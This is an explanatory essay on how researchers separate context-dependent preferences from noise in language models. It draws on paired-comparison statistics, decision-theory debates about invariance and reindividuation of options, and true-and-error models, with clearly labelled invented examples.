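# Telling Context-Dependent Preferences from Noise in Language Models: Invariance Tests and Prediction in New Contexts

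## What a preference test records, and why answers differ between contexts

In a preference test for a language model, a researcher repeatedly asks the model to choose between described options and turns the choices into a ranking or a set of scores. A large language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it is given, and companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on these networks. Some researchers use preference tests to look for bias, for instance towards certain countries. Others test whether a model's choices are coherent enough to count as a system of values, as *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) does. Both kinds of conclusion require stable answers, but a model's answers often change. A model that picks one option in the middle of a programming task may pick the other while drafting a speech.

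Such a change might follow a stable rule that takes the situation into account, or it might come from the prompt's wording, the order of the options, or chance. Researchers have several experimental designs for distinguishing these causes, and some of the statistics behind them come from twentieth-century psychologists and food technologists.

The basic unit of a preference test is the *pairwise choice*, a trial in which the model must pick one of two described options, such as writing a short poem or fixing a small bug in a computer program. A researcher can pose the same choice in many contexts, where *context* means the situation around the choice (the task, the audience, the person asking) as distinct from the words that describe it. For example, the model may have spent the afternoon helping a programmer, or it may have been helping someone write birthday cards. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues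 (2026) make a similar distinction in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They put identical A-or-B questions inside a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video-blog script, and treat paraphrase and option order separately. They also posed the question with no task around it, and they argue that this too is a context, with its own style of reasoning.

### From a single call to a choice probability

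A *prompt* is all the text the model receives before it answers: the question, any instructions above it, and any earlier conversation. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The same model can therefore answer "A" the first time it receives a prompt and "B" the second time.

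*Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before a token is drawn. The model gives each token a raw score $z$, and the software makes the token's probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, and A's raw score is higher by 1. The probability of A is 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.88 at temperature 0.5, and 0.62 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 1.

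An *independent call* is a fresh request that contains the prompt and no earlier answers. If the researcher asked twenty times within one conversation, the model could copy its first answer or alternate for variety, so the twenty answers would carry much less information than answers from twenty independent calls.

The *choice probability* is the share of repeated calls, under one exact prompt, in which the model picks a given option. If it picks the bug in 15 of 20 calls, the estimate is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.10. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) avoids repeated calls by taking the probabilities of the answer tokens directly from the model and rescaling them. This works when the answer is the first thing the model writes. Trhlik and colleagues let their models reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing a letter, so the letter depends on the reasoning sampled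 in that call, and the researcher has to repeat the whole call to estimate the choice probability.

### A forced choice among 500 outcomes

Several later studies copy the set-up that Mazeika and colleagues published in February 2025. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. Some address the model as "you" and have it receive a kayak, become a fry cook at McDonald's, or spend an hour on an essay about Hume's *Treatise*. Others concern the world at large, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact. Each prompt presents two of these as Option A and Option B, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and an instruction to respond with only the letter, which leaves no option for "neither" or "it depends".

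They put these questions to 23 models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most experiments they sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0. They also swapped the two options and pooled the counts, so the figure for a pair is an average of two choice probabilities, one for each order. When they varied the temperature for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the average scores they fitted hardly changed (correlations above 0.99). This is roughly what one would expect for one-letter answers, because changing the temperature scales all the differences in raw score by the same factor.

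Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues chose which pairs to ask about adaptively. They began with a random set in which every outcome appeared equally often and fitted scores to the answers. They then favoured new pairs whose outcomes had rarely appeared and had similar scores, because comparing outcomes with very different scores reveals little.

Finally, they checked how often the fitted scores correctly predicted which option the model chose more often in test pairs. Accuracy rose with the size of the model. Among the largest models, the probability that three outcomes formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, but z over x) fell below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in these models "in a meaningful sense". The fit shows only that a single set of scores reproduces most of a model's choices when the questions are asked in a given way.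 Because the check used new pairs rather than new contexts, it also can't show whether a preference shifts by rule.

### Two ways to turn scores into probabilities

A *utility model* gives each option a score and derives choice probabilities from the scores. Two such models recur in this literature. The Bradley-Terry model passes the difference between two scores through the logistic function:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(x) - u(y))}}$$

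Suppose the bug has a score of 1.5 and the poem 0.5. The difference is 1, so the probability of choosing the bug is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 0.73. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, writes the model with a positive "worth" for each item, equivalent to $e^u$. The probability of choosing an item is its share of the two items' total worth, which for the bug is 4.48 out of 4.48 + 1.65. He traces the idea to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on chess competition.

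The Thurstonian model begins with a picture of the judge. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that one observer who compares the same two specimens on successive occasions, two samples of handwriting for instance, gives different verdicts. He supposed that each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer reports whichever impression is higher at that moment. An ambiguous specimen has a wide spread of impressions and a clear one has a narrow spread. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, each option has a normally distributed utility with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the fluctuations of the two options are independent:

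$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which gives the share of the distribution below a given value. If the means are still 1.5 for the bug and 0.5 for the poem, and both standard deviations are 1, the fraction is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707, and the probability of choosing the bug is 0.76. If the poem's standard deviation is 2 instead, the probability drops to 0.67 even though the means are the same, because more variable reactions to one option bring the probability closer to 0.5. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* fixes every $\sigma$ at 1, so the probability depends only on the means. This is in effect the simplest of the five cases that Thurstone distinguished.

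Bradley reports that the two formulas "give very similar results in applications" and cites a comparison that used test data on typewriter carbon papers. Their units differ, though, so a gap of 1 on one scale is not equivalent to a gap of 1 on the other.

They share a more important assumption, that each option keeps the same score whichever option it is compared with. With 500 outcomes, the Bradley-Terry model must fit 124,750 pairwise probabilities with 499 free parameters, so it could easily fail. Sometimes it fits very well. In a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 judgements, Bradley found no reason to doubt the fit. But a model of this kind can only treat inconsistent answers as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) dispute that treatment in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*.

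Neither formula has a term for the context. To account for such differences, Bradley describes fitting separate scores to separate groups of responses and testing whether the separation improves the fit. The groups can be different people or different conditions of evaluation. In one of his examples, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first judge chose the diets 1, 7 and 7 times, and the second chose them 7, 5 and 3 times. The judges disagreed, but their combined totals of 8, 12 and 10 look like near-indifference. Similarly, a researcher who pools responses from two contexts can mistake two firm patterns for one weak and noisy preference.

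### What the word "preference" covers

Here, "preference" means a pattern of choice, whether or not the model wants anything. Thurstone, writing about human judges, similarly let readers call the process behind a judgement psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, because his law did not depend on which it was. Chawla and colleagues also say only that a model's behaviour looks *as if* preference orderings had generated it.

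The set-up itself gives some reason for this caution. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which come from asking, from revealed preferences, which come from choices, and Mazeika and colleagues say they rely mainly on stated preferences. The models never received the options they chose. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) went further by testing whether fitted preferences affect how well a model works. All 28 of its utility fits passed a threshold of 85% accuracy on pairs left out of the fit. The researchers then gave each model a task framed as a competition and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. That outcome ranked either high or low in the model's own fitted scores. If the scores measured something like wanting, one would expect better work for the high-ranked outcomes. The paper instead found what its subtitle calls a "utility-behavior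 gap".

The scores do carry over to some other choices, however. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. This still leaves open a question about context that Trhlik and colleagues raise but do not try to answer. When a model's choices shift between a news article and a Reddit post, the choice data don't show whether its preferences shifted or it made a different guess about what the user expects.

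### Five explanations of one gap

Suppose a researcher makes 20 calls in each of two contexts. The model picks the bug 15 times in the programming session and 9 times in the birthday-card session, so its estimated probabilities of choosing the bug are 0.75 and 0.45. (These figures, like all the poem-or-bug figures below, are invented.) At least five different situations could have produced these estimates.

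The least interesting reason answers differ is *sampling noise*, which is variation between answers to an identical prompt. If the true probability of choosing the bug were 0.60 in both contexts, two batches of 20 calls would still differ by six or more roughly one time in thirteen. A researcher who tests hundreds of pairs will therefore see many such differences. A thousand further calls of each prompt would bring both estimates to about 0.60.

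Suppose the gap remains after those thousand calls, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.45. The researcher then notices that the first prompt offered the model a chance to "fix a small bug", while the second referred to "debugging some faulty code". She swaps the phrases and finds that the probability is 0.75 with the first phrase and 0.45 with the second, regardless of context. This is a *wording effect*, a change in choice probability caused by a paraphrase intended to keep the meaning the same.

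A *position effect* can produce the same two numbers. Suppose the bug was Option A in the programming session and Option B in the card session. When the researcher tries both orders in both contexts, the bug gets 0.75 whenever it comes first and 0.45 whenever it comes second, which averages to 0.60 in each context. As with the paraphrase, the context had no effect, and the difference came from something that changed along with it, in this case the order of the options.

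If the gap persists across more calls, other wordings and both orders of the options, the context does affect the choice. Two contexts can't show whether it does so by a rule, because any two numbers fit some rule, so the researcher tries six more. The table gives two invented outcomes, each as the probability of choosing the bug.

| Context | Idiosyncratic context effect | Conditional preference |
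|---|---|---|
| Programming session | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Writing birthday cards | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Reviewing a colleague's script | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Setting up a web server | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Writing software tests | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Polishing a song lyric | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Drafting a wedding speech | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Composing a limerick | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The right-hand column shows a *conditional preference*, one that differs between contexts according to a stable rule. The model chooses the bug more often when it is already working on software and the poem slightly more often when it is not. In Bradley-Terry terms, the bug's score minus the poem's score equals −0.2, plus 1.3 if the context involves software. This is a simple *context rule*, a fitted function from features of a context to preferences between options. It gives the probability of choosing the bug as 0.45 in the writing contexts and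 0.75 in the software ones, close to every figure in the column. It also predicts about 0.75 for a context the researcher has not tried, such as repairing a database.

The middle column shows an *idiosyncratic context effect*. Each figure recurs when the researcher repeats the prompt, but no rule seems to carry over from these contexts to others. However, the four low figures all come from ceremonies (birthdays, a wedding) or checking work (a review, software tests), so perhaps the model likes bugs less in those contexts. The researcher can test this rule on a new ceremony, such as a retirement toast. If the bug gets 0.70 there, she would have been wrong to accept a rule that only fitted the figures she already had. She can also make the opposite mistake and call an effect idiosyncratic only because she never thought of the feature that governs it.

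Several of these effects can be present in the same data, so finding one does not rule out the others. Whether a conditional preference is also *consistent* is a separate question in the theory of rational choice.

### Two senses of "noise"

People use "noise" for both sampling variation and the idiosyncratic effects in the middle column of the table. Sampling variation is the difference between answers to an identical prompt, and averaging over more calls reduces it. An idiosyncratic effect recurs every time the same prompt is used, so averaging measures it more precisely but doesn't remove it. It counts as noise because it doesn't help predict answers to other prompts.

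Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling noise, but it can exaggerate a small difference between contexts. Suppose the model answers with one letter, and at temperature 1 it chooses the bug with probability 0.52 in the programming session and 0.48 in the card session. At temperature zero the software always picks the more likely letter, so the researcher records the bug every time in the programming session and never in the card session. An almost indifferent model then appears to reverse its preference completely, so perfect repeatability is poor evidence of a rule.

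Mazeika and colleagues touch on the second sense. They observe that larger models choose more decisively, but add that decisive choices could still be "merely random arrangements". Such an arrangement can stay the same from one call to the next. A Thurstonian model fitted to answers pooled from many contexts cannot separate the two senses, because the same $\sigma$ absorbs both, along with any conditional preference.

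### The question each design answers

- *Repeated sampling*: if the researcher sends the identical prompt again, how much do the answers vary, and could that variation alone have produced the gap?
- *A paraphrase battery*, a set of prompts that pose the same choice in different words: does the gap persist across wordings, or does it follow a phrase?
- *Counterbalancing*, which presents every pair of options in each possible order equally often: how much of the choice belongs to the option, and how much to its place in the prompt?
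- *Comparison across contexts*: do changes of context move the choices further than rewording and resampling do, as Trhlik and colleagues report?
- *Prediction in held-out contexts*, whose choices played no part in fitting the context rule: does the rule forecast what the model chooses there, and how near does the forecast come to the *noise ceiling*, the best score that sampling noise would allow any model to reach?

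## When a change of context justifies a change of choice

If a model's choices follow a rule across contexts, whether they are also consistent depends on which differences between the contexts count as differences in what the model is choosing. Philosophers, economists and psychologists argued for decades about which differences count when people choose. Most of their arguments also apply to language models, because they concern patterns of choice and how to describe them.

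### Description invariance

The usual starting point is the principle of *invariance*, often called description invariance, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). It holds that different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference. Two descriptions represent the same problem if the decision maker would agree, on reflection, that they do. People should then make the same choice under both, even if they haven't reflected. Tversky and Kahneman consider the principle so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it. They think it is harder to give up than *transitivity*, the requirement that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.

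People nevertheless violate invariance. In one study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, respondents chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some read that of 100 people having surgery, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after a year and 34 are alive after five years. For radiation, the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Other respondents read the same statistics as numbers of deaths, which were 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Only 18% of those who read about survival favoured radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible than clinic patients. Tversky and Kahneman argue that this happens because cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger advantage than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%.

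In another of their examples, 150 people made two decisions at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% gambled on the gain and took the sure loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. That pair has the same odds and is $10 better in either case. When people saw the two combinations already added up, they always picked the better one.

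Invariance applies only to two descriptions of the same problem, so a researcher who claims that a model violates it must show that her two prompts pose the same problem. This is often plausible when the prompts are paraphrases, but much less plausible when they differ in context.

### When the menu changes the option

The economist Amartya Sen argued that the set of options on offer, the *menu*, can change what it means to choose one of them. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells a case that he credits to Sen. A host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and keeps whichever one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and, out of politeness, the small apple over the big one. These choices form a cycle, but that doesn't mean the guest is confused, because taking the big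 apple is greedy when it leaves the host with a small one and unremarkable when it leaves her with an orange.

Choices can also be *menu-dependent* because the menu carries information. In a version of Luce and Raiffa's 1957 example, a diner orders chicken when the restaurant has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frog's legs. He doesn't want the frog's legs, but he infers from them that the kitchen is good enough to trust with steak. Sen called this the epistemic value of the menu.

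Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. An observer who had only the fruit data and had never heard of politeness would have to record an inconsistency. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, responded by testing whether choices can be rationalized given a particular norm, which somebody must first specify.

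The same reasoning can be applied to the bug and the poem. Fixing a small bug continues the work in a programming session, but interrupts it in the middle of a batch of birthday cards. A model that treats the option differently in the two prompts may therefore be responding to a difference that matters, even though the option's description is the same.

### The triviality problem

This defence is very easy to extend to more cases. The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), used this fact to argue against *moderate Humeans*, who hold that no preference is irrational by itself and that only combinations of preferences can be. Mamou breaks Broome's argument into seven steps. They run roughly as follows, with the reasons that *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) gives for the central character, Maurice.

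1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle and still seem reasonable.
3. The cycle disappears if "home" is two options, home after turning down Rome and home after turning down the mountains. Maurice ranks the first of these at the top and the second at the bottom, with Rome and mountaineering in between.
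4. The same move works on any cycle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The new ranking is transitive whatever A, B and C are, so without a limit on redescription, transitivity rules out nothing.
5. There are two ways to set a limit. One can refuse to treat certain outcomes as different, or one can allow the difference and require people to be indifferent to it.
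6. A moderate Humean can do neither, because both involve calling some preference irrational by itself.
7. She must therefore accept every pattern of preference as rational, or stop being a Humean.

The fourth step matters most for preference tests, and it applies beyond cycles. A researcher could list "the bug in a programming session" and "the bug in a birthday-card session" as separate options, each with its own score. A model that reversed itself in every new context would then have perfectly consistent preferences over a very long list of options, and the researcher would learn nothing from finding it consistent.

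Filipović illustrates what needs excluding with an investor called Herb, who cares only about returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. Treating Fiat as two options, depending on the alternative, makes his ranking transitive, just as splitting "home" did for Maurice, so something else has to distinguish the two men.

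Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a *justifier*, and says that a fact is a justifier if it changes how good the outcome is. If staying at home really is cowardly when the alternative is the mountains, Maurice has a justifier. Herb presumably has none, since a Fiat share pays the same whatever he turned down to buy it. The drawback of Broome's answer is that someone must judge which differences matter, because no formal test of consistency can be used to decide this.

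Filipović doubts that anyone can make this distinction in a principled way. He changes Maurice's story so that Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Whether feeling silly is a justifier depends on whether it changes how good the day is, but that seems to depend on whether Maurice can reasonably treat the two days at home as different, which was the original question. If feeling silly counts, Filipović sees no reason why Herb's hatred should not. If it doesn't, he sees no reason why Maurice, who minds feeling silly, should care about Broome's rule.

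James Dreier (1996) objects in *Rational Preference* that Broome's rule is too strict, and that Maurice's own attitudes can justify the split. Dreier accepts the split if Maurice cares about the relation between the options, and he tests for this with preferences that no real choice could reveal. He asks Maurice to imagine staying home as it is when the alternative is Rome, with no cowardice involved, and to compare that with mountaineering. If Maurice prefers home under that description, his ranking is consistent. If he failed to notice that his preferences formed a cycle, or noticed and didn't care, he is irrational.

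Filipović points out that Herb passes the test, because he can sincerely prefer Fiat-next-to-Renault to Volkswagen. Mamou argues that some people who should pass the test also fail it. In his example, Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for other reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But a trip to Italy makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home, so she prefers home to Rome. Nothing in her story suggests that she would prefer home-when-the-alternative-is-Rome to the mountains, so she fails Dreier's test, although her choices make as much sense as Maurice's. Dreier could check every such imagined comparison instead of one, but Mamou thinks this is too much to require of anyone who wants to show that she is rational.

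Mamou thinks decision theory starts only after someone has written down everything the chooser cares about. Judging whether that description is good is a matter for a separate theory, which he doesn't supply. Filipović replies that Herb would happily write down his feelings about Volkswagen. He prefers to keep the options coarse (home, Rome, mountains) and to accept that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences over them. Coarse options have the advantage of being the ones people actually trade. Someone could charge Maurice a small fee each time to swap mountaineering for Rome, then Rome for home, then home for mountaineering, and his finely split ranking would not protect him. Broome considers this a trick, like stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him.

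These proposals establish that a researcher needs a list of the contextual differences that justify a change in a model's choice, but none of them provides a ready-made one.

### What a paraphrase can reveal

Even a paraphrase, which is meant to leave the problem unchanged, can justify a change of choice. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, by the psychologists Sher and McKenzie (2006), showed why. Two statements are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. "75% lean" and "25% fat" are logically equivalent descriptions of ground beef, but a speaker has some reason for picking one, and a listener can learn from the pick. Sher and McKenzie call two descriptions *information equivalent* only if the listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used.

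The argument takes one line of probability theory. Let C be some fact that matters to the listener, and suppose the speaker is more likely to use description A when C holds than when it doesn't. Then, with B as the only other description available,

$$P(\text{A} \mid C) > P(\text{A} \mid \text{not } C) \;\Rightarrow\; P(C \mid \text{A}) > P(C \mid \text{B}).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the beef has a prior probability of one half of being leaner than usual. Speakers say "75% lean" 80% of the time when it is leaner than usual and 40% of the time when it is not, and otherwise say "25% fat". A listener who hears "75% lean" should then put the probability that the beef is leaner than usual at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67. One who hears "25% fat" should put it at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25, so the two listeners have good reason to rate the beef differently.

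In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie suggest that researchers used the weaker standard for so long because they imagined themselves placing a fact directly in the participant's head. Anyone who knows that beef is 75% lean can work out that it is 25% fat, so the two facts support the same conclusions. But the participant learns that *somebody said* "75% lean", which is not equivalent to somebody having said "25% fat". Sher and McKenzie therefore amend the principle of invariance to require the same decision only when descriptions are information-equivalent.

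There are rival explanations of the beef result. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the traditional one, that "lean" has more pleasant associations. Leong (2017) describes another, that people who read "lean" begin by recalling points in the beef's favour and so recall more of them overall. Either explanation would make the effect a bias. A conference poster by Leong (2018) provides some evidence that listeners do draw inferences. When speaker and listener were competitors, speakers stopped choosing their descriptions by what was usual, and listeners stopped drawing different conclusions from different descriptions. If the effect came only from associations, it would not obviously depend on whether the speaker was a competitor.

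The defence has limits. Sher and McKenzie find strong evidence of leakage when the two descriptions concern a single proportion, as with the beef, but they are much less sure about choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. Leakage also doesn't obviously excuse the people who lost $10 by not considering two decisions together.

A language model learns from text in which people chose their words for reasons, so it may make the same inferences. A wording effect could therefore be an error or a sensible response to what the wording suggests about the person asking. The two phrases from the earlier bug example, "fix a small bug" and "debugging some faulty code", are not even logically equivalent, since only the first specifies that the bug is small. Researchers who build paraphrase batteries have to check for such differences.

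### Three readings of one pattern

Even if everyone agrees that a change of context justifies a change of choice, the choices alone may not show what changed. For example, a commuter might usually take her umbrella on grey mornings and leave it at home on clear ones.

She may have a *fixed desire combined with different beliefs*. She always dislikes getting wet equally, but she thinks rain is more likely on grey mornings. She may have a *conditional desire*. She likes the look of an umbrella much more under a grey sky than under a blue one, whatever the chance of rain. This desire is the same every morning, but the choice it supports depends on the sky. Or her *desire may have changed*. The clear mornings came first, when she hardly minded getting wet. Then a downpour soaked her and she began to mind more, and the mornings since have happened to be grey.

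A formula from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, which Mamou applies to Maurice, helps to show how these can coincide. The desirability of a proposition $p$ is the average desirability of the different ways $p$ could come true, weighted by how probable each is given $p$:

$$\mathrm{Des}(p) = \sum_i \mathrm{Des}(p_i)\,P(p_i \mid p)$$

Suppose carrying the umbrella has desirability −2 for the commuter and getting wet has desirability $-w$. Leaving the umbrella then has desirability $-w \times P(\text{rain})$, so the advantage of taking it is $w \times P(\text{rain}) - 2$. For the conditional desire, $w$ is zero and the pleasure of the umbrella's appearance replaces the first term.

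| Reading | Advantage of taking it, clear morning | Advantage of taking it, grey morning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed desire, different beliefs | 4 × 0.25 − 2 = −1 | 4 × 0.75 − 2 = +1 |
| Conditional desire | 1 − 2 = −1 | 3 − 2 = +1 |
| Changed desire | 2 × 0.5 − 2 = −1 | 6 × 0.5 − 2 = +1 |

In the Bradley-Terry model, she takes the umbrella with probability 0.27 when the advantage is −1 and 0.73 when it is +1. All three commuters have these same two probabilities, so more observations on the same mornings will not distinguish the commuters.

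Other mornings will distinguish the three readings. If a reliable forecaster tells her on a grey morning that it will certainly stay dry, she still takes the umbrella with probability 0.73 under the conditional desire. Under either of the other readings, the advantage of taking it falls to −2 and the probability to 0.12. On a clear morning after the downpour, with her beliefs about rain on clear mornings unchanged, she takes the umbrella with probability 0.73 if her desire has changed and 0.27 otherwise.

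Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether preferences or guesses shift, a question that concerns the first two readings. The prompt can help separate these readings, for instance by stating in both contexts what the user expects. The third reading applies less readily to a language model, because independent calls all go to the same trained network. But further training could change the network, and earlier text in a long conversation might shift what the model favours.

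### Naming the features in advance

The triviality problem also arises in statistics. If a researcher gives the bug a separate score in each of eight contexts, she can fit any eight choice probabilities exactly, including the idiosyncratic ones in the earlier table, but she will learn nothing about a ninth context. A rule based on a feature of the contexts, such as whether they involve software, is better only if she had few features to choose from.

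In the idiosyncratic column of that table, four contexts had high figures and four had low ones. There are 70 ways to pick four contexts out of eight, and two of them (the four high ones or the four low ones) match the split perfectly. A feature that applies to four contexts at random therefore has a 1 in 35 chance of matching. If the researcher names one feature before she sees the data and it matches, she has some reason to take it seriously. If she looks at the data first and then tries 20 unrelated features, the chance that at least one matches is 44%, and she can probably think of more than 20.

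A researcher should name the relevant features before she sees the model's choices, and state her rule precisely enough that some result in a new context would count against it. For example, "the model prefers the bug when the context involves software" could fail the first time she tries a database repair. But no result could count against "the model prefers the bug when the context makes that appropriate" unless she also says beforehand which contexts those are. She can then test the rule on held-out contexts.

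Such a test replaces Broome's requirement that a difference justify a preference with the requirement that a difference the researcher named in advance predict one. A preference can meet the new requirement without being justified. In a variant of Herb's story, Filipović has him mark down Italian car shares whenever the alternative is German, because of Italy's subordination to Germany in the Second World War. An observer could test this rule on another pair of Italian and German car makers, and Herb might well choose as predicted every time. His preference would then be conditional and entirely predictable, but it would still be a poor basis for picking shares.

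## Repeating the same question: one noisy ranking or several mixed

A difference between a model's answers in two contexts is hard to interpret without knowing how much its answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Researchers can measure this variation by sending the identical prompt many times in independent calls. Repeats measure the amount of sampling noise well but reveal much less about its source. Some researchers treat the varying answers as one ranking of the options plus noise, while others think the model draws on several rankings.

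### The precision of a choice probability

If the true choice probability is $p$ and the researcher makes $n$ independent calls, the standard error of her estimate (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| True choice probability | 10 calls | 20 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

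Halving the error takes four times as many calls. The formula underestimates the error when every answer is the same. If a model picks the bug in all ten calls, the estimate is 1 and the calculated error is zero, but a true probability of 0.8 would produce that result about 11% of the time.

The gap between two contexts is less certain than either estimate because its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two estimates' squared standard errors. For the earlier probabilities of 0.75 and 0.45, the standard error of the gap is 0.21 with 10 calls in each context, 0.15 with 20, and 0.07 with 100. The gap of 0.30 is therefore about twice its standard error with 20 calls and more than four times with 100.

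Repeats can still be needed at temperature zero. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a 120-item personality questionnaire three times at temperature zero, with each item in a separate call. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the same answer in all three runs on every item, but GPT-4-Turbo did so on only 84% of the items.

### Birnbaum's true-and-error model

People also give different answers to the same question on different occasions, and psychologists have studied why for much longer. Michael Birnbaum separates two reasons, changes of mind and mistakes. In *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (2013), he assumes that a person has a true preference at any given time but reports the opposite with probability $e$, the *error rate*. The person might misread the problem, misremember it or press the wrong button. Birnbaum traces the idea to a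 1971 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic.

To estimate $e$, the researcher presents the same choice twice within a block of perhaps 50 trials, with many other choices in between. The model assumes that the true preference stays the same within a block but may change from one block to the next. If the person truly prefers the bug throughout a block, her two answers disagree only when exactly one of them is an error. This happens with probability

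$$e(1-e) + (1-e)e = 2e(1-e)$$

If a person's error rate is 0.1, two repeats within a block disagree 18% of the time, whichever option she truly prefers and however often her true preference changes between blocks. The researcher can therefore estimate the error rate from how often repeats disagree, then use it with the overall choice proportion to estimate how often she truly preferred each option.

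In one of Birnbaum's hypothetical examples, two sets of data each contain 100 blocks, and in both the person picks option B on 60% of trials. In the first set, the two answers within a block disagree in 20 blocks, which implies an error rate of about 0.11 and a true preference for B in 63% of blocks. In the second, they disagree in 48 blocks, which implies an error rate of 0.4 and a true preference for B in every block. A researcher who looked only at the 60% couldn't tell whether the person changes her mind or makes many mistakes.

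The model predicts that "A, then B" will be about as common as "B, then A", so 32 blocks of one order and 12 of the other would be strong evidence against it.

Birnbaum reports that he and a colleague, Bahra, found people who reversed their answers to all 20 choice problems from one block to another. Even if every answer were a coin toss, this would happen only about once in a million comparisons, so a change of mind is more likely. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, objected to two other statistics that Birnbaum had used as evidence against independent answers. They argued that the tests' false-alarm rates were unknown and that the results didn't replicate within the same participant. Birnbaum rejects both objections. The dispute is about how often people change their minds during an experiment and does not affect the algebra.

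### Why independent calls cannot separate the two

Independent calls to a language model have no equivalent of a block, because nothing carries over from one call to the next. If the model has more than one disposition, each call draws one independently.

Suppose one model always prefers the bug but has an error rate of 0.1. It picks the bug in 90% of calls, and two calls disagree with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$, or 18%. Another model never makes an error but has two dispositions, one that favours the bug in 90% of calls and one that favours the poem in the other 10%. Two of its calls disagree when they come from different dispositions, which also happens 18% of the time.

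Even a million calls would not distinguish the two models, because both produce independent answers that favour the bug with probability 0.9, which makes any sequence of answers equally probable under either. Intermediate cases fit equally well, such as a model that prefers the bug in 95% of calls and has an error rate of about 0.056. Repeated sampling of a single pair can measure the choice probability as precisely as the researcher likes, but it can't show how much of the variation is error.

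### Repeats within one conversation

She could try to recreate Birnbaum's block inside a conversation by asking about the bug and the poem, asking some unrelated questions, and then repeating the first question. If a disposition lasts for a whole conversation, the error-free model with two dispositions would never contradict itself within a conversation, while the model with the error rate of 0.1 would contradict itself 18% of the time.

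This works only if the first answer doesn't influence the second. A person may have forgotten her first answer after 25 other questions, but a language model can copy an answer that is still in its prompt. Copying would reduce disagreements, so the researcher would underestimate the error rate and attribute too much of the variation between conversations to changing dispositions. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) recommend a fresh session for every prompt in a chat interface because, they argue, a model often keeps its later choices in line with its earlier ones, though they don't measure how strongly.

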